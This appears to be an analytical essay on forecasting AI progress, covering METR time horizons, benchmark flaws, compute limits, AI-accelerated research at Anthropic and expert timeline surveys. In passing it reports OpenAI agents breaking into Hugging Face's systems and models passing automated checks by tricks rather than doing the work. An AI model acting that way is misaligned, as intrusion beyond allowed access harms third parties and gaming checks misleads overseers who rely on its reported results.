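The growth rate seems more reliable than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's testers were on average faster or slower than the people we want to compare AI with, by about as much as individual testers differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. At a four-month doubling time, that would move the projected date for reaching a given horizon by almost five months.

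The same analysis found that counting the testers' failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR ignores these failures when it calculates a task's length, so it underestimates how long hard tasks take people. The growth rate could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best testers, because those tasks would look shorter than they should and recent progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

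Witkin is much more critical in *Against the METR graph*. He argues that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's own peers, and that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The sample is a good reason to distrust any particular number of hours, but a weaker reason to doubt the growth, because an error that makes all the times 50% too long doesn't change the doubling time.

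The curve also assumes that every doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons without that assumption, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

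This makes the progress from GPT-4 (about 4 minutes) to o1 (about 40 minutes) less impressive than it looks, and the progress since then more impressive. Projecting further is hard because there could be another flat stretch above 16 hours, or a steep one. We won't know until somebody tests AI on many tasks of that length.

### When the test stops working

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and others it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which is why the upper end of its interval is 66 hours. Lee cites a warning from METR's David Rein that the estimate is very noisy. In May 2026 METR said its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The latest points on the curve are therefore the least certain, but they strongly affect any recent growth rate.

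Adding longer tasks takes a lot of human work. If three people each attempted 20 tasks that take a month of work, they would need about 10,000 hours in total, or five years of full-time work for one person. Many of the attempts would fail, and newer models might be released before the last tester finished.

METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that results are weaker on tasks that require judgement.

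Other people estimate horizons indirectly. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, and Naam describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. Benjamin Todd, who founded the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR could not check the rule for tasks that long, so even this estimate of current models is an extrapolation.

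A test with a maximum score can suddenly stop measuring progress. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI had solved. A straight line through the two scores rises by 6.6 points a month and passes 100% less than two weeks after the second. The line can't continue past that point, whether or not mathematical ability keeps growing.

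The two FrontierMath scores also come from different sets of problems. Epoch's correction addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including those in the easier tiers. Faulty problems may therefore have caused some of the early failures, but they can hardly explain a rise of more than 90 points.

Errors mattered more on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test with 500 programming problems from real software projects. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models failed most often. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. If those checks rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score only about 84% on the whole test. Someone who saw scores level off near 84% could easily conclude that AI progress was slowing. The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which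 raises scores. Epoch AI now rates the test as flawed.

Even with sound tasks, the result can depend on the scoring rules. Testers have to decide, for example, how to score a run in which the model passes an automatic check by a trick instead of doing the work. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs, and METR warned that the figures weren't robust. That gap is more than four and a half doublings, or about 18 months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

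### Easily checked tasks

Software can score all of METR's original tasks. As METR acknowledges, the tasks also involve no other people or AI agents, rarely limit resources and seldom penalize mistakes. Office work is often harder in all of these ways.

Progress should also be fastest on tasks like these, because models can practise on them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, though the data went back only about a year before the first reasoning models.

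Naam argues that results are very different on real work. OpenAI and Google have published how often their models succeed at tasks employees gave them. By his calculation, the 80% horizon on this work was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he allowed for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The estimates based on the capabilities index were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very fast progress, overestimated the horizon by a factor of more than 100.

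Part of the gap comes from using different people as the basis for comparison. Employees at an AI company are experts in their own code, and METR's generally skilled testers may take up to ten times as long to do the same work. If that accounts for a factor of ten at OpenAI, the remaining gap is a factor of 3.3, or less than two doublings.

A constant gap would also matter less than it seems, because exponential growth makes up a factor of 33 in about five doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the horizon on real work would trail the horizon on tests by about 20 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied. If the gap is widening, adding a fixed delay won't correct a date based on METR's growth rate. But four months is a short period, and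 employees may give a better model harder tasks, which would hide some of its improvement.

METR's November update also included tasks without a clear right answer. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the tests useful, but they rated the work of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This is progress, but two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

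### Shortages and pauses

Trends in AI continue partly because companies keep spending more on it. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before. If spending kept growing at that rate, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of what the US economy now produces in a year. Growth in computing will almost certainly slow before then, unless chips become much cheaper.

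Computing shortages can also arrive without warning. Clubic reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned capacity for tenfold growth in a year, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. Processors that serve customers can't train new models at the same time.

Developers can sometimes increase one use of computing much faster than their total computing. *METR Time Horizons* argues that this happened with reinforcement learning, which trains models on checked results. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's computing, the company can increase it tenfold with little effect on its other uses. Once it uses half, doubling it would leave nothing for anything else. The article therefore predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027 from its recent rate of about tenfold a year. METR's November results don't show that this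 slowdown has begun.

Developers can also slow down on purpose. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and announced a broader pause in September. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. But according to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI had released version 6.2 of both Astra and Sol by late November.

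If the horizon doubles every four months, a two-month pause would leave it half a doubling behind the trend, which is far too little to see in measurements as noisy as METR's. A two-year pause would leave it six doublings behind, at a 64th of its projected length. A pause that long would need wide agreement, and a curve fitted to past results can't predict whether that will happen. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call for a slowdown from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it.

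### After AI reaches the human level

Even if we correctly predict when AI will reach a human threshold, we still won't know how large its lead will become. Chess programs kept gaining rating points at about the same rate after they passed the champions, but forecasting systems caught up with the best humans in 2026 and haven't yet moved clearly ahead. Both trend lines were rising before AI reached the human level, and neither could have shown whether AI would then pull ahead.

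The time horizon is especially unsuitable for measuring a lead over humans, because its unit is human working time. If nobody can do a task, there is no time to record. METR already has to use rough estimates for tasks that none of its testers completed. A model could become far better at work that no human can do without its time horizon changing.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the broader objection that no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same increase in ability, whereas each degree on a thermometer is the same increase in temperature. Going from one hour to two and going from 100 hours to 200 are both one doubling of the horizon, but we have no way to tell which is the bigger improvement.

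### Progress that beat the projections

Most of these problems make projections too optimistic about AI, but forecasters have also been too pessimistic. In February 2025 the leading model had a horizon of about an hour. At the original doubling time of seven months, the best model a year later should have reached just over three hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and even the lower bound of its interval is 5 hours.

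A more recent case concerns models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. Researchers used data up to April 2026 to predict that the time horizon for such answers could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and estimated 30 minutes for the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra, released in September 2026, is probably already at 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of the test tasks, but Astra's horizon is very likely above 7 minutes.

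The errors go in both directions. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have produced an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 3 hours.

### Could AI research make the trend steeper?

Projections could also turn out too slow if AI speeds up its own development. Better models help researchers build the next ones sooner, and those help even more. Suppose one doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Four doublings then take just under 14 months instead of 16, and infinitely many would fit into 40 months. That is impossible, so the speedup would have to stop at some point. If research gets harder instead, and each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, four doublings take almost 19 months. After only a few doublings, the accelerating and slowing trends are hard to tell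 apart in noisy data.

The September figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on how much of their research AI leads or completes couldn't show which curve is right, because they didn't measure whether the models themselves were improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure that directly. Anthropic let four researchers spend 11 weeks studying its internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewing its staff.

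They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own capabilities index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

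This was more than many people had expected. METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, and Greenblatt had expected one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help.) In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that the company's models from July had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

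*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend on Anthropic's index at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the speed-up. If five points still correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, the doubling time has fallen from about four months to two. The horizon would then grow from 4 hours to a working month in 11 months instead of 21.

There are good reasons not to rely on that calculation. The index mostly covers easily checked tasks, and METR says progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the new rate look faster by comparison. dprkay shows that a sudden jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data quite well, so part of the improvement could be a one-off gain. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano,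 who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up.

Outsiders can't easily judge these explanations, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that publishing the causes would help competitors speed up too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics already doubted whether METR could act as a check on Anthropic, since METR depends on the company for access.

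METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion. One possible bottleneck is the work that AI doesn't speed up. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, the total speed-up could be only about two. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the total time falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54, a speed-up of about 1.8. If AI did its half instantly, the speed-up would still be only 2.

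On this simple model, the trend can get much steeper only if AI also takes over the slower half. At Anthropic, AI still works mainly as an assistant, and McCandlish says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Designing useful tests of AI systems is probably part of that slower half, and METR's staff haven't yet seen an AI system do it.

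## What surveys and expert forecasters expect

Researchers can ask informed people when they expect AI to reach a given level, instead of extending a trend line. An expert can weigh things that no single curve includes, such as a chip shortage or a weakness that the tests miss. But the dates from recent surveys and forecasts run from 2027 to 2098, and much of that range comes from differences in who answered and exactly what they had to predict.

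### From human level to superintelligence

Few surveys have asked how long AI would take to go from matching people to far surpassing them. Müller and Bostrom asked this in a questionnaire they sent to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Assuming no major disruption to science, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that it would exist by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

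Müller and Bostrom then asked respondents to suppose that such AI existed and to estimate the chance that superintelligence, defined as AI that greatly surpasses every human in most professions, would follow. The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within 30 years, so the typical respondent expected AI to gain a huge lead over the best humans, but not suddenly.

Only 170 people replied, and 72 of them had attended conferences on general AI that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. The median among those 72 was 90% within 30 years, compared with 50% among the 29 who replied from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors. People who attend a conference on general AI probably already think it is coming, so the combined figure partly reflects who was surveyed.

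The median year respondents gave for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040, but the mean was 2081. Respondents could enter any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers pulled the mean up.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has run much larger surveys since 2016. They define high-level machine intelligence more strictly, as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

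AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2023. About 10% responded, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Together they gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, so the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024.

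AI Impacts also asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, and the date for even odds was 2098. It is odd that this date is later than the one for machines doing every task better and more cheaply, because such machines should be able to do every job. The gap was even larger in 2023, when *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that different participants answered the two questions that year, so no individual's answers were necessarily inconsistent. But if a change of wording can move the date by more than half a century, most respondents probably don't have a precise date in mind.

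Each survey respondent gives a few pairs of years and probabilities. To get a single date, analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement calls.

The leading AI companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts recruited from, so its survey probably reached too few of their researchers, which could make its forecast dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers may know more because they see unreleased models, but people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to join those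 companies.

The 2042 date is also almost two years old. Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the results. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% of the researchers thought AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Only 6% thought there was already superintelligence, meaning AI that considerably exceeds the best human experts across many fields. The sample is small, but this is one of the few surveys to ask researchers separately about AI that matches skilled people and AI that greatly exceeds the best ones.

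### The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys superforecasters and a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and others. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the survey round from 20 April to 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and cost no more than five times as much as a human.

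The institute asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%. If it does happen, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

The experts' answers therefore imply only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is the 80% chance that it ever happens times the 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it ever does. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the second figure would have to be 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, which suggests a date of about 2057. This calculation is rough, because the medians for different questions may come from different people.

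Forecasters on Metaculus give much earlier dates. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2020 their median date for the first "general AI system" was 2062. By July 2026 it was October 2032, among about 1,900 forecasters. A second Metaculus question, about "weakly general AI", had a median of August 2028. Anyone can join Metaculus, so people especially interested in AI may answer these questions more often.

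### The AI Futures Project

The earliest detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which has changed its dates several times. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. That December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the group's previous model had.

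Forecasts then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the 80% horizon he thought full automation would require, from three years of human work to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier.

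METR's report on Anthropic led to the biggest change in forecasts. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this milestone as roughly the point where an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

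Several methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because most of the methods rely on the same evidence from Anthropic, such as METR's estimate of the speed-up and employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them. If that evidence is misleading, most of the dates are wrong in the same direction.

Another problem with the February date is that it comes from outcomes that were very unlikely under the group's model. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November, the speedup that the group infers from METR's report. To get the new date, the group kept its old model and looked only at simulated futures that match the faster progress. Lifland and colleagues couldn't firmly establish why the model had been wrong. They published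 quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warn that there may be errors.

Others who take the same evidence seriously are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He thinks it would be a clear mistake to rule out superintelligence that year, but worries that some people now treat it as the default. *Mother Jones* reports that even most people who fear extreme risks from AI expect them in a few years rather than a few months. It also describes them as a small circle, so they probably influence each other's forecasts.

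### Why the dates differ

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | AI does most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | All occupations are fully automatable | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
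| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An AI company prefers AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

Some of these events are much easier to achieve than others. AI could match a typical person in most professions without being better than the best person in any of them. Even the institute's demanding definition would allow one professional in ten to outperform the AI. None of the events in the table requires AI to be far ahead of the best humans. Müller and Bostrom asked about that separately, and so did Cybernews.

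The definitions don't explain everything, though. The AI Impacts definition includes physical work and the institute's doesn't, so the institute's date should be earlier, but it is eight years later. The two groups of experts may disagree. The institute's respondents also had to predict when a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after AGI is first built.

Forecasters also disagree about how quickly AI will improve once it can do AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks AI systems that can do this research could build much better AI within months, while the median respondent to Müller and Bostrom gave only a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI. Those respondents had reason to expect a longer wait, because they were starting from AI that matches typical workers, which is a lower level than AI that can do AI research. They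 also answered more than a decade before METR found signs that AI was speeding up its own development.

The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but the group also calls for an industry-wide pause. If companies pause and 2027 passes without such a system, we won't learn whether the forecast was right.

Surveys are good evidence of how much informed people disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. But surveys are weak evidence of when the events they ask about will happen. A larger sample averages out random differences between respondents, but it won't correct the forecast if most AI researchers underestimate how fast AI is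 improving.

### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasters have badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in three years, though Alpöge's guidance makes this weaker evidence of what AI can do alone.

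The median expert surveyed by Murphy and colleagues gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That is 4 percentage points a year if spread evenly over 15 years. The event happened about a year after the report came out.

The panel also underestimated how fast METR's time horizons would grow. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that the longest 80% horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

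Other forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll from the early 1970s in which about a sixth of 67 computer scientists expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters as a whole had predicted higher scores on AI tests than models achieved that year. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher scores. Naam found that *AI 2027* greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI could do in 2026.

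Mathematics suits AI unusually well, so the mathematics results don't show that every other forecast date is too late. Someone can also be surprised by test scores without changing their date for superintelligence, if they never thought the tests measured the abilities that matter most.

### Company leaders and sceptics

Kokotajlo and colleagues note that by April 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Murphy and colleagues found that most of their panel's forecasts fell far short of such claims. Some people who have worked at these companies expect even faster progress. People Matters' *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027* reports that Tao Lin, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave the end of 2027 as his personal forecast for broadly superhuman AI. NDTV's *Superintelligent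 AI Could Be A Year Away* quotes Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, as saying in October 2026 that superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away.

The chief executives have an interest in forecasting early dates, because investors pay more for a company that may soon automate most office work. This doesn't explain all the early forecasts. Turner has left Google DeepMind, and Lin wants AI development to slow down and puts the risk of human extinction at about 20%, views that are unlikely to attract investors. But a sincere forecast can still be wrong, and both have spent years among colleagues who also expect rapid progress.

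The best-known sceptics have interests too. In September 2026 Yann LeCun said language models were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, and he has founded a company to develop a different kind of AI. Gary Marcus disputed that month that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, and he has built much of his public reputation on criticising such claims. His point that 26 students outscored the AI systems at the 2025 olympiad was correct but was out of date a year later.

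LeCun's claim is harder to test than the executives' predictions because it has no deadline and concerns only one kind of AI. If another method produced AGI by 2030, both LeCun and the executives would be right. If nothing that most experts would call AGI exists by April 2030, the executives' predictions will have been wrong.
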